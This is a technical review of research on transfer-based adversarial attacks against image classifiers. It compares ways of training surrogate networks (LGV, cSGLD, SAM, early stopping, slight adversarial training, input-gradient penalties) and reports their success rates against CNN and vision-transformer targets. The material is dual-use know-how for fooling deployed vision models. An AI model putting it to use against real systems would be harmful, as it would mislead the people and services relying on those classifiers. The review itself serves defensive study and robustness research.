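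Gubri and colleagues conclude that the directions in which SGD moves the weights have generic properties that help transfer. This is surprising, because two networks with different random starting weights have no reason to use the same weight for the same purpose. A simpler explanation is that borrowed deviations may help just because they are the right size for each layer. Deviations from a real training run are larger in some layers than in others, whereas the random noise had the same strength in every layer. Scaling the noise separately for each layer could distinguish the two explanations.

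### The surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis

Gubri and colleagues also attribute LGV's success to flatness. Their surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis is that the losses of the two models, as functions of the input, have similar shapes but are slightly shifted relative to each other. Suppose the target's loss is an exact copy of the surrogate's, moved by $s$. An adversarial example at a peak of the surrogate's loss then misses the target's peak, and the target's loss falls short of its maximum by about

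$$\tfrac12\, s^\top H s ,$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves down from the peak. In one dimension with a shift of 0.3, the shortfall is 0.9 if the curvature is 20 but only 0.09 if it is 2. The attacker can't see the shift, but a broad peak makes it matter less.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction. This eigenvalue was 558 for the ordinary network, 168 on average for individual LGV models and 30 for the model with averaged weights. Gubri and colleagues found the same ranking when they moved each model's weights a fixed distance in random directions and recorded how much its loss rose.

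These measurements need care because they depend on the scale of the weights. ResNets contain layers that normalize their inputs. Doubling the weights that feed such a layer leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the curvature along those weights to a quarter.

The hypothesis concerns flatness in input space, which Gubri and colleagues examined separately. They took the plane through an original image, its LGV adversarial example and an adversarial example from the ordinary network, and averaged the losses over 500 such planes. The loss had a narrow peak for the ordinary network and a broad one for the LGV ensemble. The contours for the ResNet-50 target resembled LGV's with a slight shift, as the hypothesis predicts. This is suggestive, but each plane covers only two of about 150,000 input dimensions.

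Flatness can't be the whole explanation. Individual LGV models are flatter than the ordinary network, yet attacking one of them usually works less well than attacking the ordinary network. This may be because the individual LGV models are poorer classifiers.

The averaged model's success doesn't prove that flatness improves transfer either. The model is very flat, but attacking it also approximates attacking all 40 models, so its advantage could come from cancelling out their individual quirks. The flattest model also wasn't always the best single surrogate. Against ResNet-type targets, a model partway between the average and the ordinary network did better, although its loss still looked flat.

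Gubri and colleagues conclude that the attack needs both the flat region and the whole spread of models. The control results fit Zheng and colleagues' classification of LGV as a model-diversity method at least as well as they fit an explanation based on flatness.

### A sign of dependence on architecture

The 40 models vary much more along some directions in weight space than along others. Gubri and colleagues used principal component analysis to rank these directions by variance. They then rebuilt the surrogate using only the top few directions and gradually added the rest.

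Against ResNet-50, the transfer rate rose almost in proportion to the share of variance restored, so the directions of high variance mattered most. The other ResNet-type targets roughly followed this pattern. Against Inception v3, almost every direction contributed equally, regardless of how much the weights varied along it. DenseNet-201 and VGG19 fell in between.

This suggests that LGV works partly by reproducing the differences between similar networks. The main variations in a ResNet-50's weights during training seem to resemble its differences from other ResNets. They are not especially relevant to an Inception network, where LGV may help mostly by supplying many different models. The variations still do better than random noise there, at 25.3% compared with 13.5%.

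The best settings depended on the target's architecture too. A learning rate of 0.1, twice the value that Gubri and colleagues used throughout, worked best against both Inception targets. The transfer rate against these targets had begun to fall by the fiftieth attack step, while against the ResNets it had levelled off.

Every surrogate in these experiments was a ResNet-50. The results give some idea of how transferability changes as the target becomes less like the surrogate, but they don't show how it changes when the surrogate has a different architecture.

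### Deep ensembles and a Bayesian sampler

An earlier paper from the same group tested several surrogate designs and justified the use of many models in another way. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat the target's weights as a random draw. Even an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data can't know its final weights, which depend on random starting values and random batches. The attacker's best choice is the change that most lowers the average probability of the true label over all the weights the target might have:

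$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\; p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta).$$

Here $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the training data $D$.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained independently from different random starting weights. If they share the target's architecture, data and optimiser, they come from the same distribution of trained networks as the target, and with enough of them no other surrogate should do better. But each network needs a full training run.

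Cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD) is a sampler that approximates the posterior in a single training run. Each cycle starts at a high learning rate, which moves the weights to a new region. The learning rate then falls, and towards the end of the cycle the sampler adds random noise to SGD and saves a few models. On ImageNet, five cycles of 45 epochs gave 15 models. Gubri and colleagues compared these models with deep ensembles in attacks where both the surrogates and the target were ResNet-50s, at a perturbation radius of 4/255.

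| Surrogate | Training epochs | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary network | 130 | 57.8% |
| 2 independent networks | 260 | 74.3% |
| cSGLD | 225 | 90.8% |
| 5 independent networks | 650 | 92.8% |
| 15 independent networks | 1,950 | 98.3% |

Independent training still gives the best surrogate when computation is unlimited, but matching cSGLD would take between four and five independent networks and about 2.5 times the computation. LGV's 95.4% isn't directly comparable with these figures because the LGV study kept only images that all eight targets classified correctly. Those images were probably harder to attack, and an ordinary surrogate reached only 45.3% on them.

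Some of cSGLD's most impressive results are explained by near-zero input gradients in the ordinary networks it was compared with. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, cSGLD reached a 92.4% success rate, while 15 independent networks reached only 62.1%. But for 59% of the test images, an ordinary network's input gradient was so small that the software treated it as zero, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. This happened for only 3% of the images with cSGLD.

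The benefit of cSGLD depended heavily on the surrogate's architecture. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, it raised the transfer rate against DenseNet-121 from 23.4% to 61.5%, compared with an ordinary network trained for equally long. With MNASNet, a small CNN designed for mobile devices, the rate against the same target rose only from 7.8% to 8.3%, and the rate against another MNASNet fell from 29.2% to 25.3%. The sampler ran on MNASNet without difficulty, so even among CNNs, a technique can run on an architecture without improving transfer.

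An experiment with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) counts against the Bayesian explanation. Researchers regard HMC as the gold standard for Bayesian networks, so it should give excellent surrogates if transfer depends on sampling the posterior accurately. It is too slow for anything but tiny models, so Gubri and colleagues tested it on MNIST with a network that has one hidden layer. Against a target of the same design, HMC's transfer rate was 1.2%, compared with 58.8% for one ordinary network and 61.8% for cSGLD. Vanishing gradients can't easily explain this, because they were nearly as common in the ordinary networks as in the HMC models. Perhaps a surrogate needs to resemble the networks that SGD produces, whether or not these are typical of the exact posterior.

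Two other methods in the comparison collected models around a single minimum, as LGV later did. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights along the SGD path and samples new models from it. Fast geometric ensembling saves a model in each of many short learning-rate cycles. Both did worse than cSGLD on ImageNet. LGV probably succeeded later because it used a higher learning rate, 0.05, compared with 0.001 for SWAG on ImageNet and at most 0.0001 for fast geometric ensembling.

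### Later tests

Another group, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), tested LGV against newer attacks in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They used a ResNet-50 to attack ten CNNs on 5,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 8/255. The average transfer rate was 27.7% for an ordinary surrogate, 72.3% for LGV, and 62.9% for the best of six attacks that change the input or the gradient calculation. LGV therefore kept its large advantage with other images, more targets and a larger radius.

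Their own method did better still, at 91.3%. It draws a new model from a Gaussian distribution over the weights at every attack step, so it never has to reuse one. It also fine-tunes the centre of that distribution for ten epochs to lower the worst loss nearby:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\Delta w\|\le\lambda} L(w+\Delta w).$$

This is close to what SAM does and, like SAM, needs a second gradient at each step. The fine-tuning therefore involves more than plain SGD, but it still requires nothing specific to images.

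Li and colleagues measured each part's contribution on CIFAR-10, where attacks from an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 43.1% of the time on average against six other CNNs. Adding random noise to the surrogate's weights raised this to 57.4%, and adding fine-tuning for nearby worst cases raised it to 79.0%. Using SWAG to learn how much each weight should vary raised it to 83.4%. LGV, which uses a high constant learning rate, reached 79.2% on the same test, about the same as the more elaborate fine-tuning with plain noise.

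Variants of one network also work better as surrogates than a small set of ordinary networks with different designs. On seven of the ImageNet targets, the better of two ensemble attacks averaged 57.5% by combining a ResNet-50, an Inception v3, a MobileNet and an MNASNet. LGV averaged 72.2% on the same seven with only a ResNet-50, as calculated from Li and colleagues' figures. An attacker can also combine variants with different architectures. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports that fine-tuning the surrogates makes attacks on several architectures more effective. Later work also combined LGV with SAM.

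Adversarially trained networks and vision transformers remained difficult targets. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, an ordinary surrogate achieved 9.3%, LGV 10.6% and Li and colleagues' method 11.0%. The surrogate and target had the same architecture, so differences in training can block transfer as effectively as differences in design. Varying the weights of an ordinarily trained network apparently doesn't produce anything close to an adversarially trained one. Transfer to vision transformers was also much weaker than to CNNs.

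*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends the Bayesian approach to the input. Its attack is equivalent to using infinitely many surrogates while also varying the input. Varying the input strengthens the attack on images but, like random resizing, makes it less general.

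## Training a single better surrogate

LGV turns one training run into dozens of models. An attacker can also change the training so that a single network makes a better surrogate. Any attack can use this network, because the attacker only has to swap in its weights. In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues compared the main ways of training such a surrogate while keeping the attack and the targets fixed.

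### Four ways to train the network

A surrogate's adversarial examples transfer best when its training stops about one or two thirds of the way through, while accuracy on new images is still rising. This is earlier than in normal early stopping, which is meant to prevent overfitting and ends training when that accuracy is highest.

For SWA, Gubri and colleagues averaged the weights from the end of each epoch in the last quarter of an ordinary training run. Some layers also store statistics about their inputs. Averaging the weights changes those inputs, so the researchers recomputed the statistics by passing training images through the network once more.

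SAM replaces each SGD step with a pair of steps:

$$u_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|_2}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\big(\nabla L(w_t+u_t)+\lambda w_t\big).$$

Adding $u_t$ moves the weights to roughly the point with the highest loss within a distance $\rho$. SAM computes the gradient there but applies it to the original weights $w_t$. Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

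The neighbourhood size, $\rho$, matters a great deal. In an invented example, a sharp valley has loss $50w^2$ and a flat one has loss $0.2 + w^2$, where $w$ is measured from the bottom of each. With $\rho = 0.05$, the worst loss within $\rho$ of the bottom is 0.125 in the sharp valley and 0.2025 in the flat one, so the sharp valley looks better. With $\rho = 0.3$, the values are 4.5 and 0.29, so the flat valley looks much better.

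Slight adversarial training runs a short attack on each training image and trains on the result:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r} L(x_i+\delta, y_i; w).$$

On ImageNet, the radius $r$ was 0.1 in Euclidean norm, about a sixtieth of the largest perturbation that a transfer attack at 4/255 can make. The inner attack took three steps on ImageNet and seven on CIFAR-10. Each step requires its own gradient, so training took four times as much computation as ordinary SGD on ImageNet and eight times as much on CIFAR-10.

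### How much each one helps

Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 surrogates and attacked ten targets on each dataset. They used the plain iterative gradient-sign attack with 50 steps and a radius of 4/255.

| Surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Early stopping | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| SWA | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |
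| SAM with a large neighbourhood | 48.8% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, early stopping gained 14 points and saved computation. On ImageNet, it gained only about two points, and SWA gained three. SAM and slight adversarial training each gained more than 30, but neither uses SGD alone. Judged by these rows alone, ordinary SGD seems unable to produce a good single surrogate for ImageNet.

However, LGV reached 53.5% in the same study using only SGD. As in the original LGV study, a single network keeps much of the gain. The appendix lists a surrogate called LGV-SWA, evidently the average of LGV's saved weights. It averages 38.7% success over the same ten targets, nearly 18 points higher than plain SWA, although both surrogates average weights from SGD.

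The learning rate probably explains the difference. Plain SWA averaged weights from the last quarter of training, when the learning rate had fallen from 0.1 to 0.001. LGV's usual rate of 0.05 is 50 times higher, so the weights it averages span a much wider region. An attacker limited to SGD can therefore build a useful single surrogate, but averaging weights from the end of a standard run isn't enough.

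SAM's success also depended on an unusually large neighbourhood. The standard size, $\rho = 0.05$, was chosen for ordinary accuracy. With that value and a smaller ResNet-18 surrogate, SAM raised the ImageNet rate only from 13.3% to 18.7%. Gubri and colleagues tuned $\rho$ on CIFAR-10, using stand-ins for the real targets, and settled on 0.3 (their appendix gives 0.4). They kept a large neighbourhood for ImageNet, where it worked well without retuning. This is encouraging for using SAM in new domains, although both datasets consist of photographs.

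The large neighbourhood slightly lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, from 75.7% to 74.5%, so SAM's advantage doesn't come from better classification. Strong regularization alone doesn't explain it either. When Gubri and colleagues varied the weight decay of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates on CIFAR-10, the best value for transfer was the one they had used to train the targets.

SAM and slight adversarial training differ by one point on average on ImageNet, but they work well against different targets, which matters more for generality. SAM did better against a separately trained ResNet-50, at 85.7% compared with 76.3%. Slight adversarial training did better against Inception v3, at 40.8% compared with 20.5%, and against DenseNet-201, GoogLeNet and both transformers tested. SAM seems to produce an excellent surrogate for networks of similar design, while slight adversarial training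 seems to give up some of that performance to do better against less similar ones.

LookSAM reduces SAM's computation by recomputing the uphill direction only once every five steps. It needed 1.23 times the computation of SGD and reached 34.9% on ImageNet and 77.5% on CIFAR-10. Another variant is stronger than SAM and needs the same amount of computation. It scales the neighbourhood to the size of the weights and changes how the two gradients combine, and it reached 53.1% on ImageNet and 85.7% on CIFAR-10.

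A SAM surrogate also raised the average success rate of each of the nine attack techniques that Gubri and colleagues tested with it. On ImageNet, the rate for random resizing rose from 47.0% to 72.5%, well above LGV on its own. LGV gained the least, from 53.5% to 54.7%, and its success rate against ResNet-50 fell from 93.3% to 88.7%.

### Why transfer peaks when the learning rate drops

The CIFAR-10 surrogates trained for 150 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 50 and 100. For each of the ten targets, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first drop.

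To test whether the timing was a coincidence, Gubri and colleagues trained five more surrogates, each with a single learning-rate drop at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer jumped after the drop in every case, though less at epoch 25, when the network was still in its initial phase of fast learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking. So the best stopping time depends on the learning-rate schedule and not on the number of epochs as such.

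They also measured sharpness in the weights throughout training, using the curvature in the sharpest direction and the total curvature over all directions. Both fell abruptly at each drop in the learning rate. As training went on, sharpness slowly rose again and transfer declined.

They explain this by picturing the loss as a valley. At a high learning rate, each step overshoots and lands on the opposite wall. Measurements of individual steps support this, since steps overshot the lowest point in their direction more often before the learning rate dropped than after. Once the learning rate drops, the weights move down into the valley, where transfer is best. Further training takes them into a narrow hole at the bottom, where the network fits its training data in a way that other networks don't share. On this account, SAM helps because it penalizes high loss near the current weights, and a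 narrow hole always has high loss nearby.

This also fits a puzzling result from the LGV study, where models saved at a high learning rate were usually poor surrogates individually. Their weights are still moving from side to side across the low-loss region, and averaging them gives a point nearer the middle.

The early-stopping result alone can't establish that sharpness is the cause, because the drop in the learning rate changes almost everything about the network. The SAM experiments are better evidence because they reduced sharpness in a different way, with the same learning-rate schedule, and transfer improved again. But SAM changes more than sharpness, and the weight-decay result shows that the choice of regularizer matters.

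The learning rate schedule can make early stopping hard to apply in a new domain. An attacker can follow the rule of stopping a few epochs after the learning rate drops without querying the target. But many networks, especially transformers, train with a learning rate that declines smoothly, so there is no sudden drop to guide the choice. Gubri and colleagues tested only sudden drops and constant rates. Even on ImageNet, the transfer rate against the two transformer targets levelled off instead of peaking.

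### The robust-features explanation

An older explanation for early stopping concerns what the network learns, and in what order. It comes from work on features by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature here is any function $f$ of the image that helps to predict the label. With labels $y$ of −1 and +1, it is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst permissible change to the image:

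$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

The rough shape of an animal may be a robust feature, while a faint texture that correlates with one label is useful but not robust, because a small change to the image can reverse it.

Gubri and colleagues cite Benz and colleagues (2021) and Nitin (2021) for the claim that networks mainly learn robust features first and non-robust ones later in training. Stopping early would then leave a network that relies on robust features, which other networks are more likely to share. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) similarly argue that slight adversarial training helps because its tiny perturbations filter out some of the non-robust features. An attack can still exploit the robust features, because they are robust only to perturbations up to a certain size.

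Gubri and colleagues tested the claim about order with Ilyas and colleagues' altered versions of CIFAR-10, some with mostly robust features and others with mostly non-robust ones. In one experiment, they trained a surrogate on each kind and attacked ten ordinary networks after every epoch. If ordinary training swaps robust features for non-robust ones, the robust surrogate should get steadily worse and the non-robust one should improve, so their success rates should cross. Instead, both peaked between epochs 50 and 100 and then declined, as a surrogate trained on the original images does.

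A second experiment reversed the roles, using an ordinary surrogate to attack four targets, one trained on mostly robust features and three on non-robust ones. Two of those three were trained on datasets in which only non-robust features help to predict the label. The surrogate was best against all four targets at the same early epoch, whereas a surrogate that keeps adding non-robust features should become steadily better against the three trained on such features.

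These results count strongly against the idea that training simply replaces robust features with non-robust ones. A weaker version is still possible, in which networks learn the most brittle and idiosyncratic non-robust features last. A surrogate trained only on non-robust features would then also benefit from early stopping. This version is hard to distinguish from the claim that late training makes a network too specific. The experiments also use transfer as a proxy for how similar two networks' features are, and they cover only ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10.

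Springer and colleagues' argument for slight adversarial training could be right even if ordinary training learns both kinds of features together, because it concerns which features a changed training objective removes.

### Why a little robustness helps and a lot doesn't

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on features. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained surrogates adversarially at many radii. Transfer improved at small radii, then got worse as the radius grew. They attribute this rise and fall to the two quantities in the *TRS* bounds, the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's.

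They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss as the input changes, averaged over images. This is easier to estimate than the worst case over all possible inputs. To see why adversarial training improves it, split the loss into two parts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)\Big].$$

If the loss is at a local minimum at $x$, the bracket is about $\tfrac12\sigma r^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature. Training therefore penalizes curvature, more heavily as $r$ grows. Most images aren't exactly at a minimum, so their leading term is $r\|\nabla_x \ell\|$, and training with a tiny radius mainly shrinks the input gradient.

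Smoothness improved rapidly at small radii and then had little room left to improve, while gradient similarity to ordinary targets fell gradually throughout. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity only at small radii.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that gradient similarity falls because the surrogate no longer trains on the same distribution of images as the target. They tested this with four common ways of altering training data. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, cutout hides a patch, and label smoothing makes each label slightly less certain. Only cutout roughly preserved gradient similarity, and only on one of two datasets. The methods that changed the labels reduced it the most.

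Label smoothing is the most informative of the four because it shows that smoothness alone isn't enough. It made the surrogates smoother on both datasets but still hurt transfer. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, it reduced the average attack success rate against four targets from 55% to about 34%. The strongest version of CutMix lowered the rate to 13%. An attacker who downloads the most accurate classifier may also get a poor surrogate, since transfer was worst with the augmentations that most improved accuracy.

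### Combining SAM with a smoother input

An attacker who can't see the target can't train for gradient similarity directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods that smooth the network without changing its data. An input gradient penalty adds $\lambda\|\nabla_x \ell\|$ to the loss, and an input Jacobian penalty similarly penalizes the gradients of the network's raw outputs. Unlike SAM, both smooth the network with respect to its input.

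The input penalties gave the smoothest surrogates. SAM improved smoothness less, but surrogates trained with it had gradients that aligned better with those of every other kind of surrogate in the comparison than an ordinary network's did. Combining SAM with an input penalty should therefore give both smoothness and better gradient alignment. The rates below are averages over four CNN targets at a radius of 4/255, calculated from the published figures. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

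| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 11% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 17% |
| Input gradient penalty | 60% | 23% |
| Input Jacobian penalty | 74% | 26% |
| SAM | 76% | 20% |
| SAM and input gradient penalty | 62% | 29% |
| SAM and input Jacobian penalty | 81% | 33% |

SAM with the Jacobian penalty did best on both datasets at this radius. The other combination was less reliable and did worse than SAM alone on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its penalty made the surrogate itself harder to fool at such a small radius. At 8/255, the two performed almost equally well.

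The improvement is especially large for targeted attacks. On ImageNette at 16/255, the targeted success rate averaged 33% for ordinary surrogates, 69% for SAM and 89% for SAM with the Jacobian penalty. However, ImageNette has only ten easily distinguished classes, so targeting one of ImageNet's thousand labels would be much harder.

In both studies, the comparison depends on the dataset. In *Going Further*, SAM easily beat slight adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but the two were level on ImageNet. Here, SAM beat the input gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on ImageNette. Regularizing the input seems to become more valuable as images get larger, though two pairs of datasets are weak evidence for a trend. The ImageNette surrogates also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while the CIFAR-10 surrogates were trained from scratch.

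These measurements complicate the claim that SAM helps because it finds flat regions. Flatness in the weights did carry over to the input, but the effect was small and unstable, so SAM's better results on CIFAR-10 can't come from a smoother input surface. They fit better with gradient similarity, since avoiding narrow minima in weight space may leave a network that has more in common with other networks. An experiment in *Going Further* is consistent with this. RAP, an attack that looks for flat regions around the adversarial example, raised the ImageNet rate from 17.8% to 26.2% with an ordinary surrogate. With a SAM surrogate it reached 56.2%, above SAM's 48.8% with the plain attack, so the two kinds of flatness seem to contribute separately.

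The triangle inequality gives only weak support to Zhang and colleagues' method for predicting similarity. They measured similarity between their own surrogates, all of one architecture, and argued that the result extends to unknown targets because angles obey the triangle inequality. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. But input gradients are rarely close. A cosine of 0.25 is an angle of about 75.5 degrees, and two such angles allow A and C to be as much as 151 degrees apart. The argument therefore relies on the cross-architecture results, which did agree with the prediction.

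### When the target changes its learning rate

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, report that lowering the target model's learning rate improves its robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. This does not contradict the advice for training surrogates, because the study used the same ten surrogates throughout, which were networks of various designs with default settings.

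In most experiments, the targets were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Zimmer and Karame varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time, attacked at a radius of 8/255, and measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the target still classified correctly. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised a single network's robust accuracy from 0% to 48% but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 95% to 83%.

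The 64% is the difference in percentage points between robust accuracy of 2% at the highest learning rates and 66% at a rate of 0.001. It comes from an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a separate part of the data. Robust accuracy was 7% at the default rate, so the improvement over normal practice was 59 points. Smaller weight decay and larger batches also helped, but the other settings generally had weaker effects than the learning rate.

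The benefit to a defender was small on ImageNet, where the experiments varied only the learning rate. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised robust accuracy by 10 points, from 11% to 21%, but reduced clean accuracy by 13 points, from 69% to 56%.

This is consistent with the surrogate results. Zimmer and Karame found that the median gradient similarity between an ordinary surrogate and the target fell from about 0.25 towards zero as the target's learning rate decreased. Similarity is symmetric, so a surrogate trained at a very low rate should also do badly against an ordinary target, which would fit LGV's use of high rates. Nobody in this comparison attacked a low-rate target with a low-rate surrogate. Matching the rates might recover some of the lost transfer, as suggested by the weight-decay experiment in *Going Further*, where copying the target's value worked best.

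Training at a low learning rate from the start tends to end in a sharper minimum. This is compatible with early stopping working best just after the learning rate falls, because those surrogates had already trained for 50 epochs at 0.1, which kept them out of sharp regions early on.

### When every surrogate is already robust

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested whether a surrogate's robustness is linked to how well its adversarial examples transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong direct attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten as surrogates against the other defended models, with nine attacks. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and they concluded that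 the surrogate's robustness matters little.

This evidence is weaker than the number 68 makes it seem, because each correlation is based on ten surrogates. With ten points, a coefficient must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

The correlation also covers a different range of robustness. Slight adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.025. The benchmark that supplied the defended models allows changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, which permits a length of up to 1.74, about 70 times as much. A comparison among heavily defended models can't show whether slight adversarial training makes an ordinary network a better surrogate. And since all the targets had defences too, an attacker can't use the correlation to work out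 how to fool an ordinary network.

Another part of the study is more relevant to that question and supports Zhang and colleagues. Averaged over the nine attacks, undefended CIFAR-10 targets had an error rate of 77% on adversarial examples from ordinary surrogates, but only 21% to 28% on those from defended surrogates, as expected if heavy adversarial training destroys gradient similarity. Defended surrogates worked slightly better against defended targets, with error rates of 19% to 21%, compared with 15% for ordinary surrogates and 12% on unmodified images.

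LGV was an exception. Starting from the most robust surrogate, it still produced an error rate of 95% against undefended targets, while no other attack exceeded 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that LGV's extra epochs of ordinary training at a high learning rate undo the network's defences. This could also explain why LGV gains so little from a SAM surrogate, since the extra epochs use plain SGD and may erase SAM's effect. Gubri and colleagues suspected such a conflict and proposed adapting LGV's collection phase to SAM.

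## Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Almost all the networks in the experiments so far were CNNs. Vision transformers are a mild test of whether the findings generalise, because the task, the training images and the permitted changes to the input stay the same and only the network's design differs.

### CNN surrogates against transformer targets

In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet targets, two of which were transformers. ViT-B/16 is a standard ViT, and Swin-S limits attention to small image windows that shift from layer to layer. The rates below are for ResNet-50 surrogates at a radius of 8/255.

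| Surrogate or attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 77.5% | 15.2% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Early stopping | 82.0% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| LGV | 99.6% | 47.9% | 8.9% | 16.4% |
| SAM | 97.6% | 42.3% | 9.1% | 19.0% |
| Slight adversarial training | 95.4% | 66.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary SGD, random resizing | 96.1% | 55.0% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| SAM, random resizing | 99.8% | 90.4% | 34.7% | 48.7% |

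Early stopping didn't help against either transformer. Each rate comes from 1,000 images, so the difference between 3.7% and 3.6% is one image. Transfer to the transformers levelled off instead of peaking, so no epoch was a better stopping point.

SAM multiplied the success rate by 2.8 against Inception v3 (a dissimilar CNN), 2.5 against ViT-B/16 and 2.8 against Swin-S. The relative benefit of surrogate training therefore seems to carry over to transformers, but success rates against them start much lower, and more than 90% of SAM and LGV examples still failed against ViT-B/16. The absolute gain is larger when the attacker raises the starting rate by other means. With random resizing, switching to a SAM surrogate added about 20 percentage points against ViT-B/16.

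By contrast, slight adversarial training multiplied the rate by about four against Inception v3, six against Swin-S and ten against ViT-B/16, so it helped most against the targets least like the surrogate. It also differs more from ordinary training than any other technique in the table.

Cutting the image into patches probably isn't what makes transformers hard to fool. One of the CIFAR-10 targets, ConvMixer, cuts the image into patches as a ViT does but processes them with convolutions. Gubri and colleagues don't list results for ConvMixer separately, but their averages imply that SAM raised the success rate against it from about 44% to 78% at a radius of 4/255. CIFAR-10 is an easier setting than ImageNet, so this is only weak evidence.

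### Both directions in one experiment

Adversarial examples often seem to transfer better from transformers to CNNs than from CNNs to transformers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tested attacks in both directions at a radius of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Skip Gradient Method, which favours gradients from the skip connections, fooled a ViT 18.9% of the time. With the ViT as the surrogate, an attack that ignores gradients through the attention layers fooled ResNet-50 47.3% of the time and Inception v3 53.9%. Both attacks change how gradients flow back through the surrogate, but in different ways, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

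In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used the same attack to test transfer from CNNs to vision transformers and from vision transformers to CNNs. They assembled 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The transfer experiments used four small surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger targets (seven CNNs and ViT-B/16).

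The adversarial training used a radius of 2/255 and a variant of the usual procedure that needs less computation. This variant repeats each batch of images four times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

The attack, momentum integrated gradients, replaces the ordinary input gradient with an average over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness:

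$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\cdot\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{20}x\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Awad and colleagues attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 16/255 and measured the target model's accuracy on the results, so lower figures mean better transfer. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual pairs of models.

| Surrogate and target | Both ordinary | Robust surrogate, ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, robust target | Both robust |
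|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| CNN to ViT | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| ViT to CNN | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |

"Robust" here means adversarially trained. The paper's text gives 11.95% for the last figure in the table, but its detailed results and overall average both fit 6.9%.

The difference between directions was small in this experiment. Before the attack, the ordinary CNN targets averaged 77.5% accuracy and the ordinary ViT target had 83.8%. Attacks from the ordinary ViT surrogate lowered the CNNs' accuracy by 36 percentage points, and attacks from ordinary CNNs lowered the ViT's by 31. With robust surrogates the order reversed, with drops of 43 points for the CNNs and 49 for the ViT. The asymmetry therefore depends on how the surrogate was trained. The experiment also can't separate the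 effect of architecture from that of size, because it had only one ViT on each side and the surrogate was much smaller than the target.

Adversarially trained (robust) models were better surrogates across architectures than ordinary ones. Adversarial examples from robust CNNs lowered the ordinary ViT's accuracy by 18 points more than those from ordinary CNNs. The effect was largest when the target was also robust: ordinary surrogates barely reduced the accuracy of robust targets, whereas robust surrogates cut it to 13% on average.

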